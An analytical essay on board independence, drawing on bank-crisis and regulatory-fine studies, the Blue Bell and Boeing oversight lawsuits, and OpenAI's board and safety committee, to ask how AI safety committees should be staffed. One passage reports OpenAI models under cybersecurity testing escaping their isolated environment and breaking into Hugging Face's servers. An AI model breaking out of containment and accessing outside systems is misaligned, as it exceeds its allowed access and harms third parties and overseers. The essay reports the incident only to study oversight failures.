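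### Financial companies in the 2007–2008 crisis

The financial crisis tested whether boards had kept risk under control. *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) studied 296 banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, each with assets of more than $10 billion. Its measure of independence counts every non-executive director, including grey directors.

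Shares in companies with more independent boards did worse between January 2007 and September 2008. The average company's shares lost 29%, and the return was about 4 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of independent directors. Companies with more independent boards also reported larger losses on their assets, which could mean either that they had invested badly or that they admitted their losses sooner.

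Two measures of risk do not support one possible explanation, that independent directors had encouraged managers to take risks before the crisis. Board independence had no significant link with a company's estimated risk of default at the end of 2006, or with how much its share price had fluctuated over the previous three years.

Erkens and colleagues found more support for another explanation. During the crisis, 57 of the companies sold new shares to strengthen their finances, and companies with more independent boards raised more money this way. When a company announced a sale, its shares fell by about 2.3% relative to the market over three days. The price of insuring its debt against default also fell, which suggests lenders felt safer.

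A hypothetical bank shows how this can happen. It owes $100 billion, and its assets will be worth either $120 billion or $90 billion, with equal probability. It then raises $4 billion by selling new shares at a fair price and keeps the money as cash.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the existing shareholders' stake | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Value of what lenders can expect to recover | $95 billion | $97 billion |
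| Lenders' loss if the assets do badly | $10 billion | $6 billion |

The existing shareholders lose $2 billion and the lenders gain $2 billion. Any government that would have had to rescue the lenders gains too. A study that judged this board by the company's share price would count it as a failure, even though the board made a dangerous collapse less harmful.

New capital may not explain the whole result. When Erkens and colleagues excluded the 57 companies that had raised new capital, the estimated loss for each 10-point increase in independence fell from about 4 points to 1 and was no longer significant. But the new estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could still be 4. Companies that raised more capital were less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis, although this was significant only at the 10% level.

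Yeh, Chung and Liu (2011), in *Committee Independence and Financial Institution Performance during the 2007–08 Credit Crunch*, examined committees instead of whole boards. They compared the performance of the 20 largest listed financial companies in each of eight countries in 2007–2008 with the two years before. Companies with more independent audit and risk committees did better during the crisis. The independence of the pay and nominating committees made no significant difference.

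This fits the idea that independence is most useful on the committees that check for danger. However, audit committees in France were about 51% independent on average, compared with 93% to 100% in the other seven countries. Unlike Erkens and colleagues' regressions, these did not compare companies only within the same country, so other problems at French banks could explain part of the result.

A committee also needs someone to tell it about the risks. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2011) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board, rather than to the chief executive, had better share returns during the financial crisis. Standard measures such as board independence mostly showed no such benefit. Banks that took risk seriously may have been more likely to choose this arrangement, so the reporting line may not explain all of the difference.

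### Fines for breaking the law

In *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021) studied harm to workers, customers and the public as well as to shareholders. They collected the 14,318 fines of at least $5,000 that federal regulators imposed on 696 American companies between 2001 and 2015. The fines totalled about $42 billion.

Companies paid more in fines the following year when a larger share of their directors were co-opted, meaning they had joined the board after the chief executive took office. This was also true for co-opted directors who were formally independent. Companies paid less in fines when a larger share of the board were independent directors who predated the chief executive.

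The size of the effect is unclear. The article reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in co-option raised misconduct by 4.3%, or $323,000 in fines for the average company. But the 4.3% is the change in the logarithm of fines divided by the average logarithm, which is not a percentage change in dollars. Under the usual interpretation, the same estimate implies that fines rose by about 30%.

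Even the 30% is unreliable, because the company paid nothing in at least a quarter of the yearly observations. The researchers added $1 to every figure to take logarithms, which means that going from no fine to a $5,000 fine counts as a rise of 8.5 in the logarithm. The estimated effect of co-option is a rise of 0.26, which could come entirely from about three companies in a hundred receiving one small fine that they would otherwise have avoided. When the researchers used the number of fines instead, the rise was only about 2%.

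Zaman and colleagues found the link for all five types of violation they examined. It was strongest for workplace violations, which include safety breaches, and for environmental ones, such as toxic releases and oil spills. They suggest that co-opted directors tolerate violations that bring small penalties or do little lasting damage to a company's reputation. The explanation may instead be that these violations are more common, which would make any link easier to detect.

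The main regressions compare companies in the same industry and year, so lasting differences between companies could explain the link. A closer test of cause and effect used 42 companies whose chief executive had died suddenly. Co-option then fell at 17 of them, and over the next three years these 17 companies' fines fell relative to those of similar companies where co-option had not fallen.

This is weak evidence for two reasons. First, most of the gap came from fines rising at the comparison companies rather than falling at the 17 companies. Second, a death removes the chief executive as well as the directors' debt to that person. If the chief executive had been encouraging the violations, fines could fall whatever the directors did.

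About 18% of the boards had a corporate social responsibility committee, and those companies paid more in fines than the others. Zaman and colleagues suspect that many of these committees were for show. But companies may set one up because they are already in trouble, just as companies with poor results add independent directors. The finding therefore doesn't show that the committees were useless, but it is a reason not to treat having one as evidence of good behavior.

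Few studies relate board independence directly to workplace injuries, product recalls or pollution. On misconduct more broadly, Zaman and colleagues cite conflicting studies on whether independent directors reduce it. Research on co-option has a similar gap. Hasan and Miah name only four studies that start from the interests of groups other than shareholders.

### Social responsibility and waste

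*Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* found that the link between co-option and weaker social responsibility was clearest for environmental initiatives and diversity programs. Independent directors appointed before the chief executive were associated with better results. However, these measures depend partly on a company's policies and programs, so a company with an impressive environmental program can score well even if it runs a dangerous factory.

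Gull, Luong and Nadeem (2024), in *Board co-option and corporate environmental orientation*, measured the waste that American listed companies produced. Companies whose boards were more co-opted produced less. The link was strongest in industries that affect the environment most, and manufacturers accounted for most of it. The reported reduction was 0.143 tons for a one-standard-deviation increase in co-option. That would be trivial for a factory, so the figure may refer to a rescaled measure of waste.

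Gull and colleagues' explanation resembles the one Nguyen and colleagues gave for patents, which is that a secure chief executive can wait for results. Cutting waste can require new equipment and a redesigned production process, which reduce profits at first and pay off later. They also found that chief executives who managed waste well were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance, particularly when they had co-opted boards.

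This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings on fines. Reducing waste is a long-term project that a chief executive may want to pursue, and a lenient board makes that easier. Preventing a violation often means stopping managers from doing something, or making them spend money on a precaution they would prefer to skip. A lenient board could therefore help a company reduce waste while making violations more likely. The evidence on fines is more relevant to a safety committee, whose main job is to check and sometimes refuse.

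The studies differ on when co-option matters. Co-option was more strongly linked to both higher fines and less waste where the chief executive had served for a short time or did not chair the board. It was more strongly linked to weaker social responsibility where the chief executive was powerful. If deference to a powerful chief executive explained all the harm, the link with fines should also have been stronger where the chief executive was powerful.

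Fatal accidents are harder to study than fines because they are rarer. Suppose 1 in 1,000 companies has a disaster in a given year, and good oversight halves the risk. A researcher would need about 47,000 yearly observations of companies with good oversight, and as many of companies without it, to detect the difference reliably. Zaman and colleagues had 5,571 in total. Court records show what directors knew before an accident, but they can't replace such a study.

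### Blue Bell's listeria outbreak

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream, so its business depended on food safety. In early 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut down all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

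A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated. He relied on a 1996 case, Caremark, under which directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for overseeing the company, or if they ignore the system's warnings. Poor oversight alone is not enough, so judges dismiss most of these claims early.

Marchand alleged that the company had found increasingly serious problems with its food safety controls in the years before the outbreak. According to Mondaq, there was no record that the board had ever discussed these problems. Management had given the directors some favorable news about food safety, but not the reports that were much worse.

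The lower court dismissed the case. Blue Bell's managers did have procedures for food safety, and the judge thought Marchand was really complaining that these had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a unanimous opinion by Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019). Its reasoning concerned what the board itself had done. As a summary on JD Supra explains, the court noted that three things were missing before the outbreak:

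- a board committee responsible for food safety
- a regular process for management to tell the board about food safety risks
- a schedule for the board to discuss those risks

Blue Bell had nominally complied with federal food safety rules, but the court held that this did not show that the board was monitoring food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the central passage, under which a court may infer that a board did not act in good faith if it makes no effort to stay informed about an issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation".

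The court decided only that the case could continue. At that stage, judges assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and no trial tested them. The parties settled in 2020 for $60 million. In a separate criminal case that year, the company pleaded guilty to distributing contaminated food.

Formal independence came up because the suit belonged to the company, so the board would normally decide whether to bring it. Marchand could go ahead without the board's consent only if he raised reasonable doubt about the impartiality of at least eight of the 15 directors. The lower court thought he had done so for only seven.

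The eighth was W.J. Rankin, Blue Bell's former chief financial officer. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the Supreme Court doubted his independence because he had spent decades at the company, the Kruse family who ran it had promoted him, and a local fundraising campaign had got a college building named after him. The lower court had given weight to Rankin's vote against the chief executive, Paul Kruse, on whether one person should be both chief executive and chair. The Supreme Court said that voting against someone on such a question is much easier than agreeing to sue them.

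Blue Bell was privately held, so the exchanges' rules did not apply to it. If they had, Rankin would have failed the NYSE's test at the time of the outbreak, because he had retired only in 2014. A few years later his old job would no longer have disqualified him, although his debt to the Kruse family would have been the same. The court, by contrast, gave weight to personal loyalties, remarking that "friendships are meaningful to human beings" (quoted in Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2019).

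Whether the lawsuit could proceed depended on Rankin's loyalties, but those loyalties don't explain why the board missed the warnings. Directors who never saw the reports could not have acted on them, however independent they were. Still, a board with fewer ties to the Kruse family might have been more willing to ask for those reports.

### Boeing's 737 MAX crashes

These two problems are easier to tell apart at Boeing, because nearly all its directors were formally independent. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

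Shareholders sued, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. As in the Blue Bell case, the court had to assume that the allegations were true.

According to the complaint, which drew on Boeing's internal records, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes. The audit committee oversaw risk but concentrated on financial risk. The board did not regularly set aside time for safety, and no procedure required management to report on it. Directors heard about safety when management chose to mention it, often in connection with production schedules. Employees had raised safety concerns inside the company, but the board had no channel for hearing about them.

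The court also considered how the board responded to the first crash. The directors held their first call about it more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. They relied on management's assurances that the aircraft was safe, and in February 2019 they put off an internal investigation. The second crash happened the following month. The ruling therefore rested on both parts of the Caremark rule: the board allegedly had no system for monitoring safety and allegedly ignored a very serious warning.

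The plaintiffs could sue without the board's consent because a majority of the directors faced a substantial risk of liability themselves. Although the directors were formally independent, they had not set up a way to learn about the company's greatest danger. Friendship and past employment played little part in the decision, but that doesn't mean the directors were free of the chief executive's influence.

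The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' safety concerns. These two terms address the board's expertise and information, which a stricter test of independence would not have improved.

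Both cases came to court because people had died. Other companies may have had equally inattentive boards and no accident, so we can't tell from the records how much a safety committee reduces the risk. Boeing's board created one in August 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. No one died, and the committee may have prevented other failures, but it still depended on getting information about what was happening in the factory.

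## OpenAI's board and safety committee as a case

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and the nonprofit's board still controls the business. That board once dismissed the chief executive, and one of its committees can now stop the company from releasing a model. Lawsuits and agreements with state regulators have made public an unusual amount of information about the board.

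### The dismissal of November 2023

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On November 17, the three outsiders and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman from the board. They announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

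Brockman resigned from the company the same day. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, a major investor that had offered him a job. Five days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat.

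Much of the evidence about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and objected to its becoming more commercial. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. At the trial in 2026, the jury heard McCauley's testimony that Altman had fostered a "culture of lying" and had been dishonest about the launch of a model called GPT-4 Turbo.

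Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, a governance expert who testified for Musk, said a board may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing the organization's mission. Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming the lawyer's facts were true. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether Altman had misled the board.

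### Did the outside directors monitor?

On one reading, OpenAI's directors did monitor management. They collected evidence from executives below the chief executive, then used a board's strongest power by dismissing a very successful chief executive. Many studies of dismissals would have missed this. A researcher who compared the chief executive's name at the end of 2022 and 2023 would find Altman both times and record no dismissal.

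On the other reading, the directors lacked the information, explanation and support they needed to make their decision last. Toner has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the old board acted within its discretion after losing trust in Altman, but it did so without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

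WilmerHale also concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. This is consistent with McCauley's testimony if her main concern about GPT-4 Turbo was Altman's honesty. But the board that commissioned the review had already reinstated Altman, and only the summary is public.

The employees' letter is weak evidence that its signers thought the directors were wrong about Altman. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that she had understood his return to be the best way to keep the organization from falling apart. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was planning a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

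The two readings are compatible, since the directors checked on the chief executive and acted on what they found but could not make his removal last. The employees' threat gave Altman the kind of bargaining power described in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, because OpenAI could have lost almost its entire staff if it replaced him. Three of the four people who had voted against him lost their seats. Altman also made a concession by staying off the board until March 2024.

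### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, with Taylor as chair and Altman among its members (OpenAI, 2024). It could only make recommendations to the full board. Fortune (2024) observed that Altman's membership might attract scrutiny, because senior safety researchers had just left and one of them, Jan Leike, had accused the company of neglecting safety. Altman left the committee that September, and it gained the authority to delay launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*).

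Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs the safety committee. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* lists three other members as of November 2025: D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former media executive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026.

The committee's present powers come partly from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before agreeing not to object to the restructuring.

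The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these terms:

- The committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety practices in both the development and the release of models.
- A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
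- Its chair can't be a director of OpenAI Group but may attend all of that board's meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

OpenAI Group's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. This is a broader mandate than most board committees have. But the contract isn't public, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety or security decision.

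### How the agreements define independence

The California agreement requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, and they can't have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment "in the determination of the PBC Board" (OpenAI Group's own board). Unlike the NYSE's test, the agreement sets no specific limits on past jobs, pay or business dealings, so OpenAI Group's directors decide whether one another's business ties matter.

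The definition doesn't cover the safety committee. The agreement bars the committee's chair from sitting on OpenAI Group's board but doesn't otherwise require its members to be independent.

Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, out of the ten who served before Christiano joined:

- Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
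- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo's company Quora is a major customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are both customers.

D'Angelo is the only one of the six on the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, adds that he personally held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes all the directors at the time of the restructuring except Altman as independent.

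OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. If it chose the NYSE, a director employed by another company wouldn't count as independent if payments between the two companies exceeded $1 million or 2% of the other company's revenue, whichever is greater. A bank with revenue of $20 billion could pay OpenAI $400 million a year without disqualifying the bank's chief executive, while a startup with revenue of $100 million would reach the limit at $2 million. The test is more likely to disqualify Taylor or D'Angelo than Vince, but the payments aren't public. OpenAI might also be exempt from the NYSE's rule requiring an independent majority, because the Foundation controls the election of its directors, though the agreement with California would still require an independent majority.

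### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says that this avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. Critics reply that the people who are supposed to oversee the company on the nonprofit's behalf are also running it. The rule that safety decisions must rest on the mission alone reduces the legal conflict but can't remove the practical one, because the same directors still have to raise money and satisfy investors.

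Both states required that a second director, in addition to Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board within one year. Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Christiano joined only the Foundation's board on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, and became a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group.

This met Delaware's condition that at least two directors not serve on OpenAI Group's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's wording is less clear. It requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone already a director in October 2025, a new appointment would not be enough. OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggests someone would give up a seat at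 OpenAI Group. But *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to the company, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

After Christiano's appointment, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors (82%) also served on the board of OpenAI Group, compared with 88% at the start. On the safety committee, the share fell from three of four to three of five. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano still need at least one OpenAI Group director to vote with them to halt a release.

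### How many directors joined under Altman

Co-option is the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. At OpenAI, this share depends on whether one counts from March 2019, when Altman became chief executive, or from November 2023, when he returned to the job. The table covers the Foundation's board as of October 2026.

| Director | Joined the board | Co-opted since March 2019 | Co-opted since November 2023 | On the safety committee |
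|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 2015; rejoined March 2024 | No | No | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | No | No | Yes |
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
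| David Vélez | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Co-option is 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82 counting from 2019 and 8 ÷ 11 = 0.73 counting from Altman's return. The second figure rises to 0.82 if Taylor counts as co-opted, which is unclear because he joined under the same deal that brought Altman back. Altman's own seat doesn't count as co-opted, although he rejoined the board after his return. The starting date makes little difference because D'Angelo is the only outside director left from before the dismissal. On the safety committee, co-option is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 from either date.

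These figures are high. The average in Coles and colleagues' sample of listed companies was 0.47, and a board one standard deviation above that would score about 0.78. The board that dismissed Altman scored only 0.17, because just one of its six members, Toner, had joined after he became chief executive. She joined in 2021 and still voted to dismiss him. The contrast fits the finding that co-opted boards are less responsive to poor performance, but it is only one case.

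The measure also can't show who chose a director. Altman was not on the board when it selected Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman, though he had negotiated over its membership as part of his return. The Foundation has no shareholders to elect its directors, so sitting directors choose new ones, and Altman has one vote among 11. Newer directors may therefore owe him less than the score suggests. But they all know what happened to the directors who dismissed him, which could discourage them from opposing him even if they feel no gratitude, and a count of appointment dates can't show that either.

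### Delayed releases and what the committee hears

In a November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Six months later, he testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

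This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management proposes, but the names of the models, the length of the delays and the reasons for them are not public. A lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that cost the company little. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer and critic of the restructuring, worried in his interview with 80,000 Hours that commercial pressure might deter members from blocking a product worth billions of dollars, and two short delays would not show whether it does.

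A more serious incident occurred in July 2026, before any release, when OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop them. OpenAI paused the tests after the models crashed an internal server on July 4 and resumed them three days later.

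It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. If nobody did, the committee could not have used its power to halt a release in response, much as Boeing's directors could not act on safety concerns that never reached them. If the committee did know, it would have had grounds to intervene, because its remit includes model development. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack.

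The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's trial coverage for The Verge, but those people work for the company the committee is supposed to check. Under the California agreement, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to staff and resources, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision in a dispute. The Foundation's directors therefore share responsibility if the committee lacks staff.

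Employees also have to be willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the committee. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms. They have an interest in defending their conduct, but the fear they describe would matter to the committee even if the dismissals were justified. They also wrote that Balesni had discussed his work with board members, so at least some directors had a source of information below the chief executive.

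### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and Altman was chief executive for about the last two of those years. Christiano left long enough ago to satisfy the NYSE's three-year limit, but a rule against all former employees would exclude him. He also counts as a co-opted director.

Christiano has still criticized the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that by joining the board he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

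The OpenAI Foundation cites this willingness to challenge as a reason for choosing him, and says people who question prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment may have been a public relations move, because it came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Both could be right, since appointing a known critic gives a company under pressure credibility and also gives the critic a vote.

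Christiano's background is also useful for the job. He knows how OpenAI trains its models and has evaluated advanced models for the US government, so he would depend less on management's explanations than directors without that knowledge. He remains an adviser to the government but will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI.

Other people also acted differently from what one would expect given their ties. Sutskever, an employee, supplied much of the evidence against Altman. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman although Quora did business with OpenAI. Kolter knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015, yet he chairs the committee that has twice asked the company to delay a model.

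Christiano's public warnings are weaker evidence than those actions, because criticizing the industry in an essay is easier than voting to block a product that colleagues want to release. He wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee doesn't publish its members' votes, so outsiders can't yet judge him by that standard.

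## What follows for independence tests for AI safety committees

OpenAI's agreement with California gives its safety committee the power to halt a release but sets few requirements for who can sit on it. The simplest fix would be to copy the stock exchanges' bright-line test for independence. Research on company boards gives reasons to adopt such a test, but also to doubt that it would be enough.

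State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to have a safety committee or define independence for its members. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

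### The case for a bright-line test

A checklist of disqualifying ties is easy to apply and verify. Candidates know before they accept a seat whether a past job or consulting fee disqualifies them, and nobody has to tell a respected colleague that they seem too close to the chief executive.

Without a checklist, the board itself usually has to judge whether a director is independent. Boards already do this under the exchanges' "material relationship" rule. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (Nili, 2017) found that boards tell investors little about how they reach these decisions.

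OpenAI's tax filing for 2018 reported eight voting directors, six of them independent. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, could identify only seven, four of whom did not work for OpenAI. Directors joined and left during the year, which may explain part of the gap, but the filing doesn't show whom OpenAI counted.

A bright-line test also excludes people with the most obvious conflicts, and would have kept Altman off OpenAI's safety committee in 2024. Guo and Masulis's study of dismissals suggests that replacing employees and grey directors with formally independent ones improves monitoring, at least at large companies. So a safety committee whose members pass such a test is probably better than one whose members don't.

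### The case against relying on the test alone

Critics of the test don't need to show that it is useless. Their argument runs like this:

1. The test leaves out ties and incentives that make directors less willing to oppose management.
2. Management can find people who pass the test but have those ties or incentives.
3. Even a willing director can't object to a danger that nobody reports.
4. A committee can therefore pass the test in full and still fail to stop an unsafe release.

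The evidence on ties that independence tests leave out is good but uneven. The most direct evidence comes from the votes of Chinese directors. The American evidence is stronger on pay and acquisitions than on dismissals, and some ties seem to help.

Whether management can find friendly people who pass an independence test depends on the company. After the 2002–2003 listing rules, small companies appointed more of the chief executive's acquaintances, while large companies' appointments hardly changed. AI developers can be as valuable as the largest listed companies, but they recruit experts from a much smaller field, so their management should find it easier to find acquaintances who pass.

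The hardest point to dispute is that formally independent directors can lack the information they need to monitor management. Nearly all of Boeing's directors were formally independent, but they had no regular way to learn about safety problems.

So it follows that a committee can fail, but not how often. The failure rate depends heavily on who chooses among the people who pass the test. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates would object to a dangerous release when it mattered. The test excludes 20 people, 15 of whom would have stayed silent. Of the remaining 80, 45 would object.

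| How five members reach the committee | Chance that at least three would object |
|---|---|
| At random from all 100 candidates | 50% |
| At random from the 80 who pass the test | 62% |
| Management picks the most agreeable of the 80 | 0% |

The test improves the pool of candidates, but 35 agreeable people remain in it and management needs only five. Real executives can't identify the agreeable candidates perfectly, so the true figure in the last row would be above zero. The example supports adding to the test rather than dropping it, because the test helps when someone neutral chooses.

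### What may not carry over to AI developers

Most of the research is about whether directors at listed companies served shareholders. A director who questions an overpriced acquisition is acting in shareholders' interests, but a safety committee that delays a profitable model may have to resist executives, investors and shareholding employees at the same time. The studies may therefore overstate how much a formally independent committee member at an AI developer would resist such pressure.

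Fan and Nguyen argue that a board-level committee would make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". That works only when safety is in the shareholders' interest. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could earn $2 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion and the release still benefits them on average.

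Expected result for shareholders = $2 billion − 1% × $100 billion = a gain of $1 billion

Expected result for everyone = $2 billion − 1% × $500 billion = a loss of $3 billion

A committee that served shareholders faithfully would approve this release.

Independent members of an AI safety committee also have a harder time getting information. Duchin and colleagues found that independent directors lowered profits at companies that outsiders struggle to understand. AI developers are probably among them, since they keep their training methods secret and few outsiders can test a model before its release. Lower profits wouldn't mean that a safety committee had failed, but poorly informed members would make poor decisions about safety too.

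The experts also know one another. Fan and Nguyen describe how Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board after Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization he founded, gave OpenAI $30 million. He left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The exchanges' test covers ties to the company, so it could miss a family tie to a competitor. Such a tie might also make a committee member too strict, because the competitor gains when a release is delayed.

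Findings about directors' motives should apply better to AI safety committees than findings about profits. People feel grateful, avoid accusing their friends and want to keep their seats whoever owns the company.

### Appointment by someone other than management

If gratitude and the hope of another term discourage committee members from objecting, someone other than management should appoint them. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani similarly recommend that companies with a controlling shareholder have "enhanced-independence" directors, whose election doesn't depend entirely on the controller. They argue that this would protect other investors while leaving the controller free to set the company's strategy.

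A safety committee mainly protects people who own no shares and so can't vote. Someone else, such as a regulator, a court or an outside trust, would have to choose members on their behalf. At Anthropic, for example, a separate trust elects some of the company's directors. That arrangement still leaves the question of who should choose the trustees.

The evidence for outside appointment is moderate. Judging by share prices after directors' sudden deaths, investors seemed to see little value in independent directors whom the sitting chief executive had appointed. But in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's Israeli study, government ministers appointed the directors, and the boards still rarely went against the chief executive.

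Outside appointment also has drawbacks. The appointing body may understand little about AI and prefer famous people to competent ones. If that body is a government that wants to use the developer's models, it has its own interest in their release.

Management can get around the arrangement by supplying the shortlist. Fan and Nguyen suggest publishing a list of AI researchers willing to serve on the website of the NVCA, the trade association for American venture capital firms. That would widen the search, but those firms invest in AI startups, so they shouldn't control who is on the list.

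Control over reappointment also matters. If management can decline to renew a member's term, the member has a reason to please management, no matter who first appointed them. That incentive seems to have held back first-term directors in China, and a single long term would remove it.

### Screening and disclosing ties

A screen for network ties would catch people whom the checklist misses, such as most of the connected directors in Fracassi and Tate's sample. For an AI developer, the screen should also cover research grants and shares in competitors or suppliers. It should be more lenient about ties to staff below the chief executive, because such ties can give a member a separate source of information.

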